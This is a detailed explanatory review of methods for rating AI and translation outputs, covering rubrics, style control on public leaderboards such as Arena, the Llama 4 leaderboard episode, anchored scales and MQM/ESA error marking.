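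The experiment separated the rating tasks and also hid the source data from workers who rated naturalness separately. Without the data, they could not tell whether a text was accurate, so accuracy could not influence their scores. Workers always saw the data when rating informativeness and overall quality, and the correlation between those two ratings rose in separate tasks, from 0.00 to 0.54 with six-point scales.

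A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean the ratings are more valid. The instructions defined overall quality as including fluency, so some correlation with naturalness should probably have remained unless the texts were all about equally fluent. On the six-point scales, agreement between raters (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.02 to 0.41 for overall quality and slightly for naturalness, but fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for informativeness. The experiment had no reference standard, so it can't show which set-up gave more accurate scores.

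Separate scores can still reveal differences that a single score would hide. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) compared 62 systems that turned restaurant data into sentences, and collected separate ratings of naturalness and quality. Neural systems generally scored high on naturalness, but some hand-built systems beat some of them on overall quality. Neural systems without strong controls on meaning often failed to express the data correctly, even when their sentences sounded natural.

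### What it costs

Scoring each criterion in a separate task takes longer, because raters have to reread the answer each time. Suppose an answer takes two minutes to read and each of five criteria takes 30 seconds to judge. Scoring all five in one sitting takes 4.5 minutes, while five separate tasks take 12.5. With three raters for each of 1,000 answers, the total rises from 225 hours to 625.

Software can do this more easily. *Autorubric*, a tool by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), asks each AI judge about each criterion in a separate request to reduce the halo effect. Three judges and five criteria therefore need 15 requests per answer.

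Checking items by hand is slow even without separate tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that skilled annotators took about 500 hours to label one benchmark item by item, at an estimated cost of $24,500. A developer with less money could collect separate ratings for only the most important criterion. For medical answers this would probably be accuracy, which raters could score before being asked about tone or clarity.

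### How checklists go wrong

An answer can only earn credit for what the checklist's writer thought to include. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked, roughly, what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. In another example, a user wanted code to convert "all cases" of one database language into another, which isn't realistic. The model-written rubric had no item for saying so, and it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything.

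Such omissions were common. Rubrics from five automatic methods included only 26% to 54% of the items in the human-written rubrics, and more than half of each method's items matched nothing in them. Some of the extra items may have been sensible, since the comparison treats one human-written rubric as complete and human writers miss things too. The warfarin rubric, for instance, has no item to catch an answer that recommends aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding.

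Other items give credit for features that a rubric should exclude. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes deliberately faulty items that are based on keywords, section headers, length, hedges or citation-like formatting instead of what the task requires. If the only criterion in the warfarin item were "mentions bleeding", an answer could pass by stating that bleeding is nothing to worry about. A hidden duplicate is also a fault because it counts the same requirement twice.

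The total can also mislead when some items matter more than others. An answer could approve of ibuprofen, mention the bleeding risk, suggest paracetamol as an alternative, recommend seeing the pharmacist and list the warning signs. It would pass four of the five items, the same as the plain correct answer, despite giving dangerous advice. The rubric should therefore include a rule, set in advance, that an answer can't win if it fails the first item. The rule only works if the judge follows it. In one RubricBench case, an AI judge noted that an answer failed a required item, then chose it anyway because it had the better explanation.

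Long lists bring a different risk. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested AI judges that used generic checklists of different lengths to look for unsupported claims in answers. The table shows the results on one dataset with human labels, and the average of the two rates.

| Number of checks | Good answers passed | Faulty answers caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
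| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

Ten checks caught a few more faulty answers but failed most of the good ones. Those answers combined information from several passages, which the human annotators accepted but the checks did not allow. The loss was much smaller on a second dataset of summaries.

A simple explanation for this result is that every extra item is another chance to fail a good answer. If a good answer must pass every item and has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing overall is 86% with three items but only 60% with ten. Human raters face this problem too. Long lists probably also tire them and make them careless, but fatigue can't explain this result because software doesn't tire.

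More items helped in RubricBench, though. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human-written items to 85.3% with eight. Those items were specific to each request, and the judge only had to choose between two answers. An overly strict item does less harm in a comparison because both answers may fail it. Most RubricBench rubrics have four to six items, which seems a reasonable length for people too.

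Some qualities are hard to turn into a list. A story can have a clear conflict, a consistent narrator and a surprising ending and still be dull. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no items lose nuance and may work poorly for creative writing.

### Do checklists make people more accurate?

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison, and its results are discouraging. In the study, 51 lawyers judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers told the AI to produce work at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate) by varying qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs with an expert-written rubric or compared the same kinds of output in pairs.

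The lawyers' preferences matched the intended order in 66.9% of comparisons, while their rubric scores matched it in 54.2%, with ties counted as half. A preference took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric. When the researchers combined the lawyers' judgments within each task, the correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. This gap looks larger than the one in individual comparisons partly because combining many judgments can turn a weak shared tendency into a nearly perfect ranking, even if that tendency reflects something other than quality.

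The lawyers' preference for the better outputs may largely have been a preference for length, since those outputs were usually longer. In a follow-up, the researchers rewrote the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, and had lawyers compare 300 pairs again. They estimated that about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave the preference method at roughly 56%, about 6 points above chance and close to the rubric's 54.2%. The comparison is rough, because rubric scores may also have benefited from length and the estimate assumes that length helps and hurts equally. Some of the extra length may also have been useful.

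The rubrics may also have measured something other than the qualities the researchers varied, since experts had written them for the original tasks. About three-quarters of the item-by-item comparisons between levels were ties. The outputs may have contained much the same required content, or experienced lawyers may recognise depth and strategic judgment that a list can't capture. Yang and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, but their results are a warning that a rubric can fail even when experts both write and use it.

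JudgmentBench and RubricBench may have different results because presentation relates to quality differently in each. In JudgmentBench, the longer answer was usually meant to be better, so a rater who liked length would often be right. In many RubricBench pairs, the answer that looks more impressive is worse, so a good rubric might keep raters from being swayed by it. Confirming this would require testing how people judge RubricBench's pairs without rubrics.

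In *DETECT* (2025), reviewers who used a refined rubric to rate simplified German texts reached an agreement of 0.75, compared with 0.32 in an earlier study that used the original criteria. But the two studies used different texts and reviewers, and higher agreement could reflect a shared bias. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve AI judges' evaluations, and that even some of the items that made the evaluations worse resembled items people had written.

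There is therefore good evidence that people are less accurate with a bad rubric than with a good one, but not that a good rubric makes them more accurate than no rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters check each rubric item and then choose the better answer overall, instead of adding up the items. Kahneman's interviewers did something similar when they scored six traits, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating.

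## Controlling what raters see and hear

Raters with a good list of criteria still notice an answer's length, layout and tone. Developers can remove these features before rating, or leave them in and correct the scores afterwards. Removal works best for features unrelated to the content, such as the model's name. Length and tone are often related to the content, and in those cases both methods can discard some of the quality that raters were supposed to measure.

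### Hiding the model's name and persona

A rater who knows that an answer comes from a famous model may expect it to be right. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, voters learn which models they compared only after voting. Some try to find out sooner by asking questions such as "What is your name?" According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site uses a language model to find these conversations and discards the votes from them, less than 4% of the total.

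Hiding a name doesn't change the answer, so it is worth doing even without strong evidence that names sway raters. A persona is harder to hide because, even if a developer leaves out its name and picture, a flattering persona also shows in the wording. If the product is a tutor or a companion, users also care about its manner, so a test that hid it would miss part of the product's quality.

Raters may also favour a familiar kind of model without seeing its name. In 2026, Arena turned some of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Raters may have grown used to that company's style, or its models may have been better at continuing the conversation.

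One way to control what job interviewers see is to withhold ancillary information, such as an applicant's test scores. Levashina and colleagues found this precaution in 37% of the interviews described in articles that collected no data, but in only 10% of real hiring interviews. It seems to be more common in advice than in practice, so researchers have few real interviews from which to learn how much it helps.

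Interviewers can also limit small talk to keep first impressions out of their ratings. Levashina and colleagues distinguish four levels, from strictest to loosest: a ban, planned small talk only (such as standard questions), a time limit only, and no guidance. None of the 31 real hiring interviews in the review limited small talk. Levashina and colleagues leave open whether limiting it makes interviews more valid, and they warn that interviewers may dislike losing it.

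The small talk in an AI answer is an opening such as "Great question!" or a closing offer of more help. A developer can delete these lines without changing the advice, but a rater judging friendliness needs to see them.

### Rating a transcript instead of audio

A transcript removes a voice's accent, pitch, pace and intonation. The voice experiments suggest that removing these would matter most for ratings of liking and trust, since the evidence that voice affects accuracy ratings is weaker. Nonverbal tactics kept much of their influence even in highly structured interviews, which is a reason to remove the voice instead of telling raters to ignore it.

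Telephone interviews hide the applicant's face but keep the voice. According to media richness theory, people find complex or subjective information harder to process when they have fewer cues, but can still handle standardised information well. Levashina and colleagues therefore predict that structure will improve phone and video interviews more than face-to-face ones. If the same is true of AI ratings, raters who use transcripts should do better with a clear criterion such as accuracy than with a vague one such as overall quality.

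Transcripts can lose content too. If a voice assistant says "forty milligrams" with a rising tone, a listener hears doubt that the transcript doesn't show. Hesitations are more ambiguous, because some speech systems add them only to sound human. The developer needs a rule for which hesitations to transcribe, and someone has to check the transcript so that the model doesn't lose marks for a transcription mistake. A transcript also can't show whether a spoken answer is easy to follow, since a list of twelve ingredients may be clear on the page but too long to remember when heard.

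### Equalising formatting and length

Software can remove headings, bullets, bold text and emoji, and show every answer in the same plain type. This prevents an answer from winning because of its layout or losing because of a formatting error. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users compared two answers during their normal chats. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often answered without formatting and tended to rank lower. When Scale AI adjusted the scores for formatting, o3 rose from ninth to fifth, while o4-mini's score improved but it stayed twelfth.

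This is indirect evidence for giving all answers the same formatting, since Scale AI adjusted the scores afterwards and did not test the same answers in plain type. The controlled experiments on formatting also found little general preference for it, apart from lists. Removing formatting can make an answer worse, because a recipe needs numbered steps, a comparison of four phones may need a table, and some code stops working without indentation. Removing only decoration is safer, as is putting all the answers into one house style that keeps steps, tables and code.

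Length is harder to equalise because shortening an answer means deciding what to leave out. A developer could avoid editing by asking every model for about 150 words, but this tests how well the models write short answers, and people may not use them that way.

### Rewriting answers in a neutral style

Rewriting can remove flattery, jargon, enthusiasm and a confident tone. The confident warfarin answer from the earlier example might become: "You can take 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day, with food. Paracetamol also works for milder pain." This version keeps the dangerous advice but removes much of what could impress a rater.

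The main danger is that the rewriter also removes expressions of doubt. For example, a careless rewriter might change "You can probably stop the antibiotics early, but I'm not sure" to "You can stop the antibiotics early." The tone is more neutral, but the claim is stronger and the answer is worse. This happened in the experiment on texts about artificial sweeteners, where repeated rewriting by AI made the cautious text more assertive.

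*Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) gives some idea of how far software can separate style from meaning. The study used an AI model to neutralise the past posts of 250 Twitter users by removing slang, personal details and cultural references. AI judges found that the neutral versions kept 94.8% of the meaning on average. The model also paraphrased a tweet in each user's style. The judges preferred its paraphrase to the human-written text about half the time when the model worked from the original posts, but 13% of the time when it worked from the neutral versions.

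The rewriting therefore kept most of the posts' meaning while removing most of what made them sound like the people who wrote them. But these were tweets, which no one had to check for accuracy. In an AI answer, the missing 5% could include the one sentence that matters. A rewriter may also silently correct a mistake, which would make the original model look more accurate than it is.

A developer can reduce these risks by giving the rewriter fixed phrases for different levels of certainty, such as "certainly", "probably" and "possibly". A second person can then compare each claim with the original. Planting a few errors in the originals beforehand would show whether rewriting removes them. These steps take time, so neutral rewriting makes most sense for a small set of important answers.

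### Correcting for style after the vote

Public leaderboards can't easily rewrite answers, because users vote on live conversations. Arena instead uses a method called style control, which estimates how much certain style features influence votes and adjusts the rankings accordingly. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, explains the method.

Without style control, the leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. Style control adds another term:

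d = strength of A − strength of B + weight × style difference

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

If d is zero, each model has a 50% chance of winning. With several style features, each has its own weight. The style difference is proportional to the size of the two answers:

style difference = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the relative difference in length is only 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 0.33, although the gap is also 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises these differences so that the weights for different features are comparable.

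A computer finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the votes together. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. If a usually terse model wins more often when it writes more, the fit attributes the extra wins to length rather than to the model's strength.

The table shows the weights LMSYS found when it controlled for all four features, for formatting alone, and for length alone. The last column uses the weights from the first column to give the chance that A beats an equally strong B when A's answer has one normalised unit more of the feature.

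| Feature | All four | Formatting only | Length only | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 50.5% |

Length matters far more than formatting. The weights for formatting shrink when the model includes length, presumably because heavily formatted answers tend to be long.

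Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to d = 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 to correct for length leaves 0.156, which means A would win 54% of votes if the two models' answers were equally long.

On the real leaderboard in August 2024, controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

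An update in April 2025 added emoji and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) reports that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. But after adjustment for length, formatting and the models' strengths, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004).

Arena has since corrected for raters' tendency to favour the answer on the left of the screen. This adjustment is much safer, because an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality.

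### Why the correction can remove real quality

LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may win partly because they are better. On a reasoning question, for example, an answer that explains each step is longer, and may also be more useful and more likely to be right. The votes alone don't show how much of the credit belongs to the extra words and how much to the explanation. Roughly speaking,

fitted weight = bias towards length + value of the useful content that usually comes with length

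Suppose that only 0.10 of the 0.249 that style control subtracts in the earlier example is true bias, and the other 0.149 comes from useful content. A fair correction would subtract 0.10 from A's lead of 0.405, which leaves a 58% chance of winning. Style control subtracts the full 0.249 and gives 54%, so A loses credit for content that helped its users. The fitted weight will instead be too small if longer answers in the data usually contain more mistakes and voters notice them. A long-winded model will then keep some of its unfair advantage.

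Measuring useful content separately, as Hou and colleagues did for scientific answers, would help. Randomised experiments would be better, and LMSYS said it planned to run some.

Correcting ratings for loading time can penalise a model for doing something useful. On Scale AI's leaderboard, users tended to prefer the model that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have associated the wait with careful thought. But some slow models were thinking for longer, and the thinking versions of Anthropic's Claude models beat the ordinary versions on hard prompts. The correction moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and may have removed some of the benefit of thinking along with any bias. Showing both finished answers at the same time would have hidden the wait without penalising the slower model.

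A user may also ask for a particular style. In the tone analysis, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the AI to "roast" them and an insulting answer did what they asked.

The weights also differ between uses, so a developer can't apply one leaderboard's weights to another set of ratings. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its leaderboard for AI search because style affected those votes differently. Scale AI found that length was strongly related to winning on its own site, where an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

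Even a perfect weight corrects only for measured features. Neither leaderboard measured how confident an answer sounded, so a wrong answer would keep any advantage it gained from sounding confident. The correction also changes the rankings but not the votes, so training a reward model on the same votes would still teach it to favour long answers unless the training included its own correction.

### The Llama 4 episode

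On 5 April 2025, Meta released two AI models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick's performance relative to its cost and reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

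LMArena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and said it would update its rules. Digital Watch reports that the experimental version's answers in those comparisons were longer and more engaging than the public version's, and that users had noticed its many emoji.

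The public version did much worse. Neowin reported that it ranked below rivals that were months old. On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, it was near the bottom of 13 models, although most of the others were newer or more expensive to run.

Style probably explains part of the difference between the two versions. When LMArena's researchers controlled for length, formatting, emoji and tone that April, the experimental version fell in the rankings. Their weights for these features suggest that its length won it more votes than its emoji did. But Meta's announcement did not explain how the experimental version differed from the public one, so the experimental version's answers may have been better in other ways too. Meta had disclosed, if only briefly, that the score came from an experimental version.

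Hiding the models' names could not have prevented this, because voters were responding to the answers themselves. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, mainly address the switch between versions. A company that wants a score published before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still test several variants anonymously and see the results in private, so they can release whichever one voters like best. The public then at least gets the model that was tested, but presentation may still have raised its score.

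### When to score presentation separately

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. For a random sample of comparisons, software splits each answer into claims, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win. The final ranking weights factual accuracy at 25% and users' votes at 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that the new method checks answers for errors, while style control estimates how much presentation sways voters.

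The two kinds of score were only weakly related, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy received more weight. Votes are therefore a poor substitute for checking the facts. This doesn't prove that style misled the voters, who may have cared more about other things, such as getting a complete answer.

When claims are averaged, adding true statements that are easy to make can raise a long answer's score. The confident warfarin answer included three true claims, about how well studied ibuprofen is, how it works and what else treats mild pain. If these and the dangerous advice counted as four claims, the answer would be 75% accurate. A serious error therefore needs its own rule, as in the earlier rubric.

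If raters score content and presentation separately, developers don't have to decide how much of a long or friendly answer's appeal is bias. If a developer wants to know only whether answers are accurate, raters should see as little of the presentation as possible without losing any claims or stated doubts. If presentation also matters, it should be a separate criterion with a weight set in advance. For a medical voice assistant, for example, pharmacists could score accuracy from a transcript, while a different group listens to the audio and scores how clear and reassuring it is.

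## Building anchored scales and marking errors

Even with good criteria, raters have to decide what counts as a 2 or a 4. One rater may give a 4 to any answer without an obvious mistake, while another saves it for nearly perfect answers. Anchored scales reduce this problem by attaching a description or an example to points on the scale. In error marking, a stricter method, raters highlight each faulty passage and rate its severity, and a formula turns their marks into a score.

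### How to build an anchored scale

A behaviourally anchored scale takes its anchors from examples of actual performance. To build one, people who know the task first collect short examples of good, middling and bad work. For AI answers, one example might be "gives the wrong fee for a refund".

A second group then gets definitions of the criteria and the examples in random order, and sorts each example under one criterion. The developer keeps an example only if most of the group, say eight people out of ten, put it under the same criterion. "Sounds sure of its facts" might get five votes for factual support and five for tone, so the developer would drop it. This step helps keep presentation out of the anchors.

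Finally, judges rate each remaining example on the scale. An example that five judges rate 2, 2, 2, 3 and 2 averages 2.2 and can anchor a score of 2. One they rate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averages 3 but makes a bad anchor because the judges disagree about its score.

The scale below measures factual support, meaning how well a source backs up an answer's claims. In the examples, a customer whose train leaves in three days asks for a refund. The rail company's policy is to refund tickets until 24 hours before departure, minus a £10 fee, and to pay within 14 days.

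| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The source supports every claim. | "Yes, minus £10. Takes up to 14 days." |
| 4 | The source supports every claim that could affect what the user does, but not a minor detail. | "Yes, minus £10. It usually takes a week." |
| 3 | The source supports the main claim, but not another claim that could affect what the user does. | "Yes, minus £10. You can also cancel on the day." |
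| 2 | The source supports only part of the main claim. | "Yes, we'll happily refund the full price." |
| 1 | The source contradicts the main claim or says nothing about it. | "Thank you for asking. Under section 4 of our conditions, we are unable to refund tickets." |

The best example is terse and the worst is polite and official-sounding, because raters might learn to score polish if all the high anchors were polished and all the low ones clumsy.

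Now suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about returning a pair of opened headphones. The shop accepts them only if they are faulty, within 30 days and with a receipt. Raters see two answers:

- **Answer A:** "Absolutely! We want you to love what you buy. You can return opened headphones within 30 days, as long as you have your receipt."
- **Answer B:** "Only if they're faulty. Bring them back within 30 days with the receipt or a bank statement."

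Answer A gets a 2 because the shop takes back opened headphones only if they are faulty. Answer B gets a 3 because its main claim is right, but a customer without a receipt could make a wasted trip. A lenient rater might call the bank statement a minor detail and give Answer B a 4, which is why the descriptions are based on whether a claim could affect what the user does.

### What interview research shows about anchors

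Most structured interviews use anchored scales, but researchers have rarely tested the anchors separately from the other components. In their 2014 review, Levashina and colleagues found only four recent articles on anchored scales. In one, Taylor and Small combined 19 studies of interviews about past behaviour. Ratings had a validity of 0.35 with anchored scales and 0.26 without them. Reliability was 0.77 with the scales and 0.73 without them.

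Better reliability alone can't explain the difference in validity. If anchors only reduced random error, validity would rise with the square root of reliability, to

0.26 × √(0.77 / 0.73) = 0.27

Levashina and colleagues suggest that anchors may also make ratings more relevant to the job, because they describe behaviour the job requires. But Taylor and Small compared different studies, and employers who take the trouble to write anchors may also ask better questions.

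Two other studies in the review looked at anchors more directly. Maurer found that behavioural anchors made raters agree more and rate more accurately, and that job experts using them did no better than people who didn't know the job. Reilly and colleagues found that anchors reduced the effect of bias related to applicants' disabilities. This result is the closest to the problem of presentation effects, since anchors made an irrelevant feature matter less. A five-point scale with an anchor at every point worked better than one with anchors only at the ends.

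In a more recent test, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026) had professional translators rate machine translations on a 0–100 scale with more detailed anchors, in steps of 5. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. The translators also got clearer instructions and a tutorial, so the anchors may explain only part of the drop. They took longer, at 167 seconds per passage instead of 151, and the ranking of translation systems did not become more stable.

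There is therefore little direct evidence for anchors. Several results suggest that they improve agreement somewhat, but of these studies only Maurer's tested accuracy directly. Levashina and colleagues called rating scales "surprisingly underresearched".

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Translation researchers have used error marking on a large scale to compare machine translation systems. Under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels it major or minor. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, turned the marks for each segment, usually about a sentence, into a penalty:

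penalty = 5 × number of major errors + number of minor errors

The two exceptions were minor punctuation errors, weighted at only 0.1, and segments too garbled to analyse, weighted at 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave fairly stable rankings while still distinguishing between systems. They did not measure how much harm each kind of error does.

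With these weights, both headphone answers would probably get a penalty of 5, for one major error each. Answer A gets no credit for its enthusiasm, because raters have nowhere to record it. But answer A misleads everyone whose headphones work, while answer B misleads only customers without a receipt, and the equal penalties don't reflect this difference. Many versions of MQM have a third level, "critical", for the worst errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical depends on the context. A developer checking medical or legal advice could define it for that context.

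Error marking also makes raters justify any points they take off. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this protects correct but non-literal translations, which a rater giving a single score might mark down for looking unusual.

### Separating the method from the raters

Freitag and colleagues used translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks competing systems every year. They compared ten sets of translations, some by people, for each of two language pairs. Crowd workers and a group of professional translators separately scored the translations from 0 to 6, and another group of professionals marked errors. The table shows how some of the translations ranked under each method and in WMT's official results.

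| Translations | Official WMT score | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human, heavily paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Human A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| OPPO system | 2nd | 6th | 5th | 5th |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP system | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |
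| DiDi NLP system | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |

The official WMT scores and the error marks produced very different rankings, but the two evaluations differed in several ways. WMT used different raters and a scale from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, its crowd workers also compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

The other columns make it easier to separate the causes. Crowd workers and professionals used the same 0–6 scale, so the large differences between them come mainly from who did the rating. The two groups of professionals used different methods but ranked the systems almost identically. The crowd scores were noisier because each segment had only one crowd rating, compared with three professional ratings, but much of that noise should average out over well over a thousand segments per system.

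Professionals also saw larger differences between systems. Their average scores for English to German ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports that crowd workers again tended to favour literal machine translations over human ones that departed from the reference, and notes that earlier research had found the same. Literal wording is easier to check against a reference, so this may be another case of raters taking a shortcut.

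For ranking systems, then, hiring professionals mattered much more than having them mark errors. Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking is better at separating systems of similar quality. Their example is two Chinese–English systems, Tencent and DiDi NLP, which were only 0.04 points apart on the professionals' 0–6 scale but much further apart in error penalties. But the two measures use different units. As a share of the range among the machine systems, the gap was 29% on the 0–6 scale and 35% in penalties, so error marking had only a small advantage.

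Error marking does give a developer more detail, because the marks show what went wrong. Most major errors concerned accuracy, and ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full penalty. The choice of method matters more when a developer wants to judge single answers, because the professionals' scores and error marks correlated at only about 0.5 for individual segments.

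Freitag and colleagues judged the other methods against error marking, so they could not test the validity of error marking itself in the same way. But both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, as one would expect from the systems of 2020. This check works less well now, because professional translators in the 2026 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues rated Gemini 2.5 Pro above a professional human translation.

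### Faster error marking

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as a simple score. They tested a cheaper method, error span annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors as major or minor but don't categorize them by type. With their marks in view, raters then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100 using their own judgment, rather than having it calculated from the marks.

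The researchers compared ESA with MQM on English–German translations by 12 systems and a person. Both methods ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality set of MQM ratings. ESA took a typical rater 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM.

The overall scores also correlated more strongly with the earlier ratings of individual segments than scores calculated from the same raters' marks did (0.227 versus 0.170 for one group of raters, and 0.250 versus 0.236 for another). As with Kahneman's army interviewers, an overall judgment seems useful once raters have looked at the parts.

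In the same translations, the professionals in the new MQM test marked 0.53 errors per segment, while those in the earlier set had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the raters. Error counts from different groups of raters are therefore not comparable, even if the groups follow the same method.

Kocmi and colleagues also planted errors by replacing parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA raters scored the original higher than the damaged version 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM raters. But ESA raters marked the damaged passage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. Some ESA raters apparently noticed a problem and lowered the score without marking it. These errors were far more obvious than a plausible false claim in an AI answer would be.

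Even professionals are inconsistent about what they mark. When MQM raters repeated the task two months later, their new marks overlapped their earlier ones in only 29% of cases. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that ratings improved when experts revised existing marks, whether a person or software had made them.

WMT now uses ESA on a large scale. For its 2026 evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to show raters several translations side by side. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the results, across 102,060 items and 48 systems. Raters labelled almost half of the errors major, but none of the marks has a category.

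Leaving out categories saves time but makes ESA less suitable for controlling presentation effects. Raters can mark both a clumsy phrase and a small factual slip as minor errors, and nobody can tell them apart later without rereading them. For AI answers, a developer could ask raters to label each error as content or style, which should take much less time than choosing from the full list of MQM categories.

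### Comparing rating formats

Showing raters several outputs together saves time because they read the source only once. In their main experiment, Zouhar and colleagues had professionals mark errors in English–Japanese translations and score each translation, with one to four versions on the screen. The table shows the results, including the gap between raters, which is the average difference between two people's scores for the same translation, out of 100.

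| Versions on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between raters | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three versions together, which gave the fastest ratings and the best agreement. They had expected that finding a mistake in one version would help raters find it in the others. But raters marked fewer errors with three versions than with one, and gave higher scores. Without a reference standard, nobody can tell whether raters stopped marking harmless differences or missed real errors.

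The format also changed the ranking. The human translation came fifth out of ten when raters saw one version at a time, and third when they saw three or four. A strong translation slightly lowered the scores of the translations shown with it, so developers should vary which outputs appear together.

In simulations based on nearly 140,000 MQM ratings, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that system rankings were more repeatable when the same person rated every system's output for a given text. Raters can therefore get some of the benefit of seeing the outputs on one screen even when they rate them one at a time.

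Best-worst choice is a quicker way to rank several outputs. A rater who picks the best and worst of four answers settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two middle answers unranked against each other. However, the best of four answers may still be bad, as may the winner of a pairwise choice, so raters can't use either format to show whether an answer is good enough to release.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four formats on the same eight texts, two from each of four language models. Direct scoring took participants 26 minutes on average, yes-or-no questions 33, best-worst choices 38 and pairwise comparisons 61. All four formats ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral last overall, but the order of the other two models differed between formats.

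Only five people used each format, so the differences may reflect the people as much as the formats. Popp and colleagues also checked validity by comparing the human rankings with each text's similarity to a reference answer. All four formats did well, but the researchers had used the same similarity measure to choose each model's worst text, which made the test easier for any reasonable format to pass.

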